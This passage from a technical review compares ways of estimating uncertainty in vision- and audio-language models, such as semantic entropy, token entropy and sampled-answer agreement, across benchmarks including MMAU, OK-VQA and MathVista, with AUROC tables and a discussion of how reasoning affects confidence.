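Suppose two answers are compared against two groups, and the first has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 while the second has 0.1 and 0.9. Each answer puts 0.48 of its mass on its own group and 0.05 on the other, and leaves 0.47 uncommitted, so the conflict is 0.48² + 0.05², or 0.23. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, nearly all the mass stays uncommitted and the conflict is below 0.001. To get a single score, Shi and colleagues convert each quantity x to exp(−x) and average the two results, so a low score means high uncertainty.

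They tested the combined score on 13 open vision-language models and three datasets. Averaged over the models, the AUROC values were as follows.

| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (60 questions) | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| MM-Vet-V2 (218 questions) | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 0.642 | 0.652 |

The combined score was ahead in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and dataset, but the gains are too small to change much for someone deciding which answers to trust. On the two larger datasets, a nearest-neighbour score that measured similarity by shared words did worse than discrete semantic entropy for all 13 models, as one would expect if differences in wording inflate the distances between answers.

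Shi and colleagues consider the split more valuable than the gain in AUROC, but the evidence for it is weak. They constructed a contradictory pair, "Cut apple" and "Wash banana", and an ambiguous pair, "Cut apple" and "Process fruit". The ambiguous pair had the higher uncertainty on all the older scores, and the contradictory pair had the higher uncertainty on theirs. A few invented cases cannot show that the two quantities separate the two kinds of disagreement in real answers. Both are calculated from the same similarities, and neither directly measures whether one answer contradicts another. "It is on the left" and "It is on the right" contradict each other but share nearly all their words, so they could well get a high similarity score and therefore a low conflict score.

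### When the answers are fixed options

On multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of the answers, so it can be calculated without an entailment model. Kuan and colleagues match each of ten sampled responses to an option, then calculate the entropy from how often each option occurs.

This makes repeated sampling and first-token entropy close relatives. Suppose the model's first token is always the letter of its chosen option, and the user samples at a temperature of 1 without trimming. Each sample is then a random draw from the first-token probabilities. Someone with grey-box access can read those probabilities from a single call, while someone with black-box access has to estimate them from counts. Ten draws give only a rough estimate, especially when the model is fairly sure. With two plausible options, the figures are:

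| Probability of the top option | Exact entropy | Chance that 10 samples all agree | Chance that 20 samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 11% | 1% |

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.95, ten samples are identical about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599), and discrete semantic entropy is then zero. In most of the remaining cases, one sample differs and the estimate is 0.33. The average estimate is 0.15, compared with an exact value of 0.20.

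These ties can greatly reduce ranking ability. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95, first-token entropy would separate them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Ten samples per question would give an AUROC of about 0.66, because most answers, right or wrong, would get a score of zero. Real probabilities are more spread out, so the loss is usually smaller.

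Trimming unlikely options before sampling makes the problem worse. Farquhar and colleagues sampled their free-text answers with a top-p of 0.9. At that setting, if one option has a probability of 0.95, no other can appear.

In this narrow setting, repeated sampling cannot contain information that the first-token probabilities lack. If a study finds that sampling ranks multiple-choice errors better, the reason must be a difference in set-up, such as another temperature, a prompt that lets the model write something before the letter, or a token score that includes more than the options. In free text, the token probabilities of one answer can show that other words were likely at some point, but not whether those words would have led to a different bird or to another name for the same one. Sampling complete answers and grouping those that name the same bird shows which is the case.

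### Errors that come back every time

Asking again changes neither the model nor the input, so the probabilities of the answers stay the same. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will all repeat it. More samples would only estimate the same misplaced confidence more precisely. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

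Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot in text models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of this drop follows from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary from sample to sample.

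The definition also depends on the temperature, which was 0.5. If an option has a probability of 0.95 against one alternative at a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 0.997 at 0.5, and all 15 samples agree 96 per cent of the time. Some errors in the self-consistent group might therefore have shown a little variation at a temperature of 1.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. However, self-consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, so a second model could expose many of them.

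Simhi and colleagues wanted to isolate confident errors that do not come from missing knowledge, so they kept only questions that a text model had answered correctly six times, once with its most probable answer and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They then put different introductions before these questions. One was in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students taking a hard test. With the new introductions, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

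For each measure of certainty, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated these new errors from right answers. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors were still classed as certain, with both semantic entropy and token probabilities. Of three scores compared as filters, the one based on the diversity of sampled answers let through the most errors. The percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and the introductions were chosen to provoke those errors, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary use.

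The confident errors also overlapped more than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the overlap between the two introductions was 17 per cent, against about 3 per cent for randomly chosen errors. The design also hints that varying the wording could help detect such errors. The model answered the plain question correctly but gave a wrong answer after a harmless change of introduction, an instability that repeating either version could miss.

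A model may be confidently wrong about an image because of how it has encoded the picture. Ta and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a bag in a photograph a "pouch" every time. They tested the idea with Qwen2.5-VL on the misleading images in ViLP, the dataset of pictures that contradict common knowledge. They used only the questions that the model answered wrongly, so a good uncertainty score should be high for all of them.

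To measure how definite the model's reading of an image was, the researchers passed the final vector for each image patch through the layer that normally turns vectors into next-token probabilities. This gives a distribution over words for each patch, and the average entropy of these distributions is the image's "visual entropy". They compared the fifth of the images with the lowest visual entropy with the fifth with the highest. Every answer in both groups was wrong, but semantic entropy was high only in the group with high visual entropy. Adding slight noise to the images raised semantic entropy in the group with low visual entropy, and the researchers based their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy, on this effect.

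The test requires access to the model's internals, so a black-box user cannot use it to find which answers are affected. It also does not establish why the model repeats wrong answers on ViLP, because a strong language prior would produce them whether or not the model had encoded the picture confidently. Each group contained at most 120 images.

The effect on ranking varied between models. On ViLP, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL, barely better than guessing, but 0.66 for Gemma 3. On a second collection of misleading images, VLM-are-biased, the values were 0.73 and 0.70, about the same as on A-OKVQA's ordinary questions.

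## Does token entropy do worse than repeated sampling in tests?

Two 2026 studies of audio-language models reached opposite conclusions. In April, Kuan and colleagues concluded that scores based on token probabilities usually performed worst among those they tried. In September, Grace and Wang found that the probability of a single token ranked errors better than ten sampled answers did. The studies share two models and five question sets, so it is possible to see where their results differ.

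### Two audio studies

Kuan and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on six benchmarks. Four test general listening. MMAU covers speech, environmental sounds and music, MMAR requires several steps of reasoning, MMSU covers fine details of speech, and SAKURA requires models to connect facts with the audio. The other two, AQUA-Bench and Audio-Hallucination, contain questions that have no valid answer or that could lead the model to report sounds that are not there.

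Across the twelve combinations of model and general benchmark, sequence entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.62, and dividing by length raised it only to 0.64. Discrete semantic entropy, calculated from the same ten samples, averaged 0.75 and beat both token scores in all twelve cases. On MMSU, its lead over sequence entropy was about 0.16 for both perception and reasoning questions.

The paper attributes the gap to answers that are fluent and likely word by word, yet wrong or poorly supported by the recording. Such answers do occur, but they can't account for the gap. An answer that is likely as a whole will also recur among the ten samples, so its discrete semantic entropy will be low too.

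Grace and Wang tested four open models on the same benchmarks except Audio-Hallucination. They asked the models to begin with the option letter and scored only that first token. The probability of the most likely first token had a mean AUROC of 0.740 and first-token entropy had 0.735, compared with 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy from ten samples. The differences are small, but the top probability beat sampling in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and first-token entropy did so in 18.

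We would expect this if the samples are draws from probabilities that the first token already gives exactly. The token score also needs one call instead of ten and is ready before the model finishes its answer. Grace and Wang also used the model's final layer to compute a more elaborate score, which measures how much the evidence for different options conflicts. It averaged 0.69.

Here are the eight general-listening cases that both studies cover.

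| Model and benchmark | Sequence entropy (April) | Ten samples (April) | First-token entropy (September) | Ten samples (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAU | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.846 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAR | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.726 | 0.697 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMSU | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, SAKURA | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.803 | 0.754 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
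| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.693 | 0.675 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMSU | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.788 | 0.758 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.753 | 0.710 |

The two teams' sampling results differ by at most 0.05, while their token scores differ by 0.09 to 0.22. They therefore disagree almost entirely about what "token entropy" means.

### The tokens that enter the score

Kuan and colleagues label the options (a), (b) and so on in their prompt and ask the model to select the best one, but they don't ask it to start with the letter. A model can then reply "(b)", "(b) a dog" or "The animal is a dog". Sequence entropy adds up the surprise of all the tokens in the reply, including those that affect only the phrasing.

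Suppose a model is certain that it hears a dog but is equally likely to write "(b) a dog" or "a dog". Its sequence entropy is about 0.69. On another question, it always writes a bare letter but is split evenly between two options, and its sequence entropy is the same. Discrete semantic entropy is zero in the first case and about 0.69 in the second, which is correct because the model is unsure of the answer only in the second.

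This problem would disappear if every answer were a bare letter. Each sample's negative log-likelihood would then depend only on its option's probability, and the average over ten samples would estimate first-token entropy. The average would also break some ties in discrete semantic entropy, which is zero whenever all ten answers are identical. For ten identical answers, the average would be 0.01 if the option had a probability of 0.99 and 0.05 if it had 0.95. Sequence entropy should then have done about as well as counting the answers. It fell 0.21 short for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, which suggests that the tokens that do not decide the option caused the gap.

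The result for semantic entropy, computed from the same samples, fits this explanation. Semantic entropy uses the same answer probabilities as sequence entropy but groups equivalent answers first, and its AUROC in the MMAU case was 0.84. The probabilities evidently contained useful information that variation in wording had obscured. Dividing by length is a poor substitute for grouping, and on SAKURA it made the score worse for all three models.

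The explanation is still an inference, because neither team scored the same multiple-choice outputs both ways. It also doesn't explain why the size of the gap varies. Sampling beat sequence entropy by 0.21 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU but by only 0.03 for Audio Flamingo 3 on SAKURA. Differences in how freely the models phrase their answers could cause this variation, and rerunning the April experiment with a letter-only prompt would test that.

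### Option order

The studies also differ in how they order the options. Grace and Wang placed the correct answer in each position in turn and averaged the results, because models tend to choose options in some positions more often, regardless of their content.

*Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this position bias in six audio-language models. Both Qwen2.5-Omni models favoured A and avoided D, while Gemini 2.0 Flash generally favoured D. Accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer by about 5 per cent for the Qwen models and by nearly 24 per cent for Phi-4-Multimodal, the largest swing. Taking the majority answer across all possible orders of the options raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMAU from 74 to 78 per cent.

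MMAU's original option order favours a model that is biased towards A. Among the 933 questions that Lin and colleagues used, the correct answer is A in 38.3 per cent and D in only 12.6 per cent. This can make an uncertainty score look better, as well as raising accuracy. The bias increases the model's confidence in its A answers, and the option order makes those answers correct more often, so high confidence appears more justified than it is.

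Rotating the options removes that advantage, which may partly explain why sampling scored lower for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU in September (0.815) than in April (0.85). But rotation should lower token scores too, so it doesn't explain why they were so much higher in September.

### Questions without a valid answer

Position matters most on *AQUA-Bench*, for which Kuan and Lee (2026) turned ordinary multiple-choice questions into unanswerable ones. They removed the correct option, replaced all the options with irrelevant ones (such as moods for a question about instruments), or asked something that can't be determined from the recording, such as the colour of a barking dog. The correct response is then "None of the above" or "Unanswerable", and in their example where the correct option was removed, it is option (e).

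Audio Flamingo 3 identified 77.5 per cent of the animal sounds in the ordinary questions. When the correct animal was missing from the list, it chose "None of the above" for only 0.7 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Kuan and Lee interpret such results as a forced-choice bias, a tendency to pick one of the listed answers even when none fits.

Grace and Wang found another cause, the position of the correct answer. Audio Flamingo 3 was right 54.5 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at positions A to D, but only 19.7 per cent when it was at E. Some of the model's apparent bias against abstaining was therefore probably a bias against the last option. The two biases can coexist. Kuan and Lee improved every model's results by explicitly telling the models to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer was right, which would not be necessary if position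 were the only problem.

The order of the options can also change what an AUROC on this benchmark means. Kuan and colleagues reported 18 per cent accuracy for Audio Flamingo 3, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.83 for both token scores and both sampling scores. Grace and Wang rotated the options and reported 55.5 per cent accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69 for the first-token scores and sampling. Kuan and colleagues' higher AUROCs may come largely from identifying questions whose correct answer was in a position the model avoids.

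The ranking of methods is less stable on AQUA-Bench and Audio-Hallucination than on the general benchmarks. On AQUA-Bench, semantic entropy scored higher than length-normalised sequence entropy for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (0.71 to 0.62) but lower for the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (0.72 to 0.75). It also scored lower for Audio Flamingo 3 on Audio-Hallucination (0.75 to 0.78). Averaged over the two benchmarks, discrete semantic entropy led plain sequence entropy by about 0.04, compared with 0.13 on the general ones.

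Few of these differences would be strong evidence on their own. The models answered 80 to 89 per cent of the Audio-Hallucination questions correctly, which leaves few errors on which to compare the methods. In the September study, neither method did better than guessing for Phi-4-Multimodal on AQUA-Bench. Asking the models to judge their own answers gave even more erratic results.

### Audio questions without options

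If wording makes token scores less reliable, they should lose their advantage when models answer in their own words. Grace and Wang tested this by removing the answer options from four of their benchmarks. They dropped SAKURA and more than a thousand other questions that make no sense without a list of answers. They used a small language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference.

The questions became much harder. Mean accuracy fell from 57.6 to 36.6 per cent, and on MMAU from 69.6 to 29.3. AQUA-Bench was the exception, rising from 49.9 to 59.4 per cent, perhaps because it is easier for a model to say that a question has no answer than to choose the option that says so. (The free-answer version also left out two of the three kinds of unanswerable question and gave a hint about abstaining.)

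| Score for a free answer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.697 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.694 |
| Share of samples that agree with the answer given | 0.693 |
| Minimum top probability | 0.691 |
| Perplexity | 0.680 |
| First-token entropy | 0.679 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.661 |

When the same four benchmarks included answer options, the first token's top probability scored 0.03 higher than sampling. Without options, neither approach had a meaningful lead. Semantic entropy beat maximum token entropy in 10 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by less than 0.02. The third score in the table compares the samples with the answer the user receives as well as with each other, which made little difference on average.

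How a method combined tokens mattered more than whether it used tokens or repeated samples. First-token entropy did less well because the first token of a free-form answer often doesn't determine what the answer will be. Negative log-likelihood came last, averaging 0.61 on MMAU against 0.68 for maximum token entropy. Its score for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 0.636, close to the 0.64 that Kuan and colleagues found for sequence entropy on the multiple-choice version. The tasks differ enough that this could be a coincidence, but both measures count every token, and both do much worse than an alternative that doesn't.

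### Short answers about images

Research on images has mostly used short free-text answers, where repeated sampling has a better record. Ta and colleagues compared token entropy with semantic entropy from ten samples on A-OKVQA and OK-VQA, two sets of questions that require outside knowledge as well as the picture.

| Questions | Model | Mean token entropy | Maximum token entropy | Semantic entropy |
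|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.702 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.529 | 0.732 |
| A-OKVQA | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.635 | 0.638 | 0.622 |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.746 |
| A-OKVQA | InternVL3.5 | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.775 |
| OK-VQA | Gemma 3 | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.703 |
| OK-VQA | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.729 | 0.724 | 0.685 |
| OK-VQA | Qwen3-VL | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.790 |

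On A-OKVQA, semantic entropy scored 0.12 higher than mean token entropy on average, and for Gemma 3 the token scores were barely better than guessing. For LLaVA-NeXT, mean token entropy scored higher than semantic entropy on both A-OKVQA and OK-VQA. The difference on A-OKVQA, which has 1,145 questions, is small enough to be chance, but the difference on OK-VQA, which has about 5,000, is probably real. Mean token entropy was also weak on the two collections of misleading images, where it scored between 0.51 and 0.54 in three of four cases. In the fourth, Gemma 3 on VLM-are-biased, it scored 0.694 and semantic entropy scored 0.700.

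Hoche and colleagues found a much smaller difference in a larger comparison, which tested seven vision-language models on four sets of questions and averaged the results over the models. Semantic entropy scored 0.664 to token entropy's 0.627 on OK-VQA, and 0.632 to 0.612 on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models. On VQA-RAD, which uses radiology images, semantic entropy scored 0.01 higher, well within the margin of error. Both methods scored 0.65 on VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people.

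The two papers report different results even for the same method. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OK-VQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.758 in Ta and colleagues' test and 0.647 in Hoche and colleagues' test, which used 2,000 of the questions and had a language model judge the answers. Whatever the cause, this gap of 0.11 is larger than most of the differences between methods, so comparisons are only safe within one set-up.

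*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can tell problematic inputs from clean ones, regardless of whether the model answers correctly. The problems were poor images, vague questions and references that could apply to more than one thing in the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy from ten samples had AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.80 on these three problems, respectively. The probability of the whole answer, which takes a single call, had AUROCs of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.82, and mean token entropy scored slightly lower.

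In the same experiments, answer length alone separated poor images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 12B, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer for 71 per cent of the poor images and 3 per cent of the clean ones, and its refusals evidently differed in length from its answers. Wang and colleagues recommend including length as a baseline. This seems particularly important for sequence entropy and negative log-likelihood, which grow with every extra token.

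### Weighting tokens by their dependence on the image

If the trouble with token entropy is that it mixes important words with unimportant ones, another remedy is to weight them. Hoche and colleagues do this with VIG-TUQ (visual-grounding token uncertainty quantification), which gives more weight to the tokens that depend most on the picture. The score is

Σₜ (a·Jₜ + b·Aₜ) Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy at position t. To obtain Jₜ, the method runs the model over its own answer a second time without the image and measures how much the next-token probabilities change at each position. Aₜ is based on the attention that the model pays to the image at that position. Both are expressed as shares that add up to 1 over the answer, and a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 5 that the researchers choose with the help of questions whose answers they know.

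In the earlier example, "It is a willow tit", the mean entropy was 0.18 because entropy was high for "willow" and low for the other four words. With a weight of 0.6 on "willow" and 0.1 on each of the other words, the weighted mean is 0.44.

| Questions | Token entropy | VIG-TUQ | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.627 | 0.653 | 0.664 |
| VizWiz | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.649 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.652 |
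| AdVQA | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.632 |

VIG-TUQ took an average of 1.37 seconds per question on OK-VQA, including answer generation, compared with 1.01 seconds for token entropy and 4.69 for semantic entropy. Using one setting of the weights per model, instead of tuning them for each set of questions, VIG-TUQ still improved on token entropy by 0.01 to 0.04 for all seven models.

A separate test supports the idea behind the weights. The researchers split the tokens of each answer into the half that depended more on the image and the half that depended less, then averaged the entropy within each half. The average from the more image-dependent half consistently ranked errors better. Much of the weakness of mean token entropy therefore comes from including words that depend little on the image.

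The method needs the model's attention weights, so it is of little use to a customer of a commercial service. It also doesn't help with confident errors. The weights add up to a + b, so the score can't exceed (a + b) times the largest entropy in the answer. If the model is sure of every word, the score is close to zero however the weights are distributed.

### Single words in longer descriptions

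Token entropy can flag a particular word, which comparing whole answers cannot do. This matters for long descriptions, where one invented object may appear among twenty real ones. *HalluWord* (2026) tests detection word by word, with 1,500 responses from each vision-language model. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.71. Detectors trained on labelled errors from the same model exceeded 0.90, but they need access to that model's internals.

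A value around 0.7 may be less impressive than it looks. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 0.71 and 0.69 for token entropy on two recent models describing everyday photographs. A score based only on the word's position in the description reached 0.78 and 0.76.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) found that token entropy did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.38 on 50 images, meaning that invented words tended to have lower entropy than accurate ones. The sample is very small and probably includes only a few dozen errors, since only 115 of 9,397 words were hallucinated in a related test with 100 images. The test also used beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several candidate sentences and favours the most probable, which may itself remove words with high entropy.

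### The version of the claim that survives

These results show that token entropy can identify wrong answers and that sampling is not always better at it. When the first token determines the answer, its probability predicts correctness at least as well as ten samples do, using a tenth as many calls. There is good evidence that adding up token probabilities over whole, freely worded answers gives a poor score, because much of the total reflects phrasing and length. For short free-text answers about images, comparing the meanings of several samples usually works better than averaging token entropy, though the margin ranges from large to none depending on the model and the test.

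The objection about confident errors also still applies, but it does not favour sampling, which draws on the same probabilities. If anything, token probabilities retain slightly more information. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) examined this on seven sets of text-only questions. Depending on the set, between 39 and 99 per cent of the hallucinated answers came with samples that all had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Among answers with such unanimous samples, token uncertainty was still typically higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven sets. The overlap was large, however, with between 21 and 56 per cent of the unanimous hallucinations having lower token uncertainty than the median sound answer. Neither score would flag those.

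The audio results suggest that users of commercial models that hide their token probabilities lose little by sampling instead. On multiple-choice questions, replacing the first token's probability with ten samples lowered the mean AUROC by about 0.03, and on free answers sampling did no worse.

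## What happens when the model reasons before it answers?

Grace and Wang told their audio models to write the option letter first, so the token scores describe a decision made before any written reasoning. Most leading commercial models reason first, and that reasoning may settle the answer before they give it. If the reasoning ends with "the pale wing panel points to a willow tit", the answer is almost certain to be "willow tit", whether or not the bird is one. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. It can happen even when the reasoning doesn't contain the answer word for word, as long as only one conclusion is left open.

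Let x be the image and question, r the written reasoning and a the answer. The overall probability of an answer is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over everything the model could have written as reasoning. Token scores for the answer depend only on the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose half of all possible reasonings settle on "willow tit" and half on "marsh tit", and the model then gives the chosen name a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The entropy of the answer is 0.06 in every run, although the model is evenly split and the entropy across runs is 0.69. The other 0.63 lies in the choice of reasoning. Someone can still find it by running the model several times and comparing the answers, or by measuring uncertainty inside the reasoning.

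### Rankings with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked each model to answer directly, then to think step by step before answering. They also ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being told to. The questions came from OK-VQA, MathVista (mathematics with diagrams and other images), MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds). Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because naming a breed should need little reasoning. They calculated agreement and sequence entropy from ten samples per question, and every token score from the final answer only.

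These are the prediction rejection ratios for the 8B models, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Score | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Mean token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| MathVista | Agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | Mean token entropy | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| OK-VQA | Agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
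| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Mean token entropy | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Mean token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, mean token entropy went from a useful ranking to one slightly worse than random, even as accuracy rose from 63.6 per cent to 70.4 and then 80.3. Agreement, by contrast, roughly doubled. Taking ten samples instead of one doesn't explain the difference between the two measures, because sequence entropy also used ten samples and fell from 0.440 to 0.279 and then 0.036.

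The other models behaved similarly. Prompted reasoning lowered the PRR of mean token entropy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. It raised the PRR of agreement in all 12 combinations outside the pet dataset, but lowered it for all four models on pets. It is unclear why the pet dataset, which tests breed recognition, is the exception.

When the models answered directly, mean token entropy beat agreement in 15 of the 16 combinations. The margin was widest for Qwen3-VL-32B on MMMU-Pro-Vision (0.544 to 0.059), probably in part because this model's sampling settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8) reduce the variation between samples. A direct answer is a single letter, so samples can differ at only one point, compared with hundreds when the model reasons first.

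With prompted reasoning, agreement beat mean token entropy in 14 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA and on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where mean token entropy led by about 0.01. Sequence entropy beat agreement by wider margins in some cases, scoring 0.463 to 0.346 for the 32B model on OK-VQA and 0.556 to 0.455 for the reasoning-trained 8B model on MMMU-Pro-Vision. MMMU-Pro-Vision answers are single letters, so differences in wording don't distort sequence entropy, and it can break ties in agreement. By rank correlation with correctness, however, agreement led on MMMU-Pro-Vision, at 0.453 to 0.390.

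Reasoning also changed which score was better calibrated. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a score's confidence and the share of answers that are right. Prompted reasoning lowered this error for agreement in all 16 combinations but raised it for answer probability in 13. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, the error for answer probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

Fewer errors can reach the user even when the ranking gets worse. Welch and colleagues also measured how often an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. On MathVista, using mean token entropy, this rate fell from 0.146 for the direct model to 0.108 for the reasoning-trained one. The improvement came entirely from the reasoning-trained model's higher accuracy, since abstaining at random would have given about 0.10. Using agreement instead of entropy gave 0.038.

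### Removing the answer from the reasoning

Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on MathVista short at different points to see when the confidence appears. At each point, they measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

A general rise in confidence does not by itself explain why the ranking gets worse, because adding the same amount to every answer's confidence would leave the order unchanged. The ranking gets worse if probabilities bunch together near 1, or if some answers gain more confidence than others for reasons unrelated to being right. Repetition appears to be one such reason, since the more often the reasoning mentioned the final answer, the more probable that answer became, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length was not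 the cause.

For a more direct test, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its final answer. They replaced every exact mention of that answer in the reasoning with a mask marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The answer stayed fixed, so accuracy could not change. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They also repeated the test on MathVista. The PRR of the answer's probability was as follows:

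| Questions | No reasoning | Reasoning | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning restored most of the lost ranking ability, while random masking restored little. This is good evidence that when the model mentions an answer in its reasoning, it inflates that answer's probability. Mean token entropy recovered less, from 0.071 to 0.329, compared with 0.481 without reasoning.

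The result was weaker on MathVista, where masking the answer recovered only a fifth of the loss and random masking made the ranking worse. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may disrupt the structured reasoning that mathematical problems need. If so, the harm from damaging the working would partly cancel the benefit of hiding the answer. The gap between answer masking and random masking was almost as large as on OK-VQA (0.23 versus 0.27). This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because random masking may remove more important steps than answer masking does. Masking single words also cannot test the broader claim that reasoning commits the model to an answer without naming it.

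The effect was most extreme in a small experiment on 200 MathVista questions, in which Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered again within the same conversation, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1. Anyone who measures agreement should therefore start a new conversation for each sample, or the model will mostly repeat itself.

### Errors that agree with each other

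Evidence from text models gives less support for using agreement between sampled answers to estimate uncertainty. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning switched on or off without changing their weights. It sampled eight answers to each question in five sets covering mathematics and science or general knowledge.

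In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Repeated errors are harder to detect from agreement between answers, and the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets. The 32B model showed similar declines, though the difference was not consistent on individual sets.

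Welch and colleagues found the opposite on three of their four datasets. The most likely reason is that "no reasoning" meant different things in the two studies. In Welch's study, direct answers averaged one to four tokens. Althoubi's models evidently wrote out some working even with the reasoning mode off, because the length of their output predicted errors on MATH-500 about as well as it did with the mode on. Adding written steps to a bare answer may create useful variation between samples, while extending short working makes errors converge. This explanation remains a conjecture because the studies also differ in whether they used images or text.

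Althoubi's results still favour comparing sampled answers over using their token probabilities. The entropy of the sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across the models tested. The AUROC for the entropy of the answer's tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 for a single model, depending on the questions. Althoubi also reports that, in the 8B model, a high answer probability predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. This finding is based on the weight of answer probability in a formula with five other signals, so it does not show that a high answer probability would predict error on its own.

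### Entropy over the reasoning

If the model settles on an answer while it reasons, its uncertainty may show in the reasoning tokens. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested this on 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. The AUROCs below cover only "yes" answers, so they measure how well entropy separates invented objects from real ones.

| Model | Entropy of the answer | Mean entropy of the reasoning | Wrong "yes" answers |
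|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 0.899 | – | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 | 34 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 | 35 |
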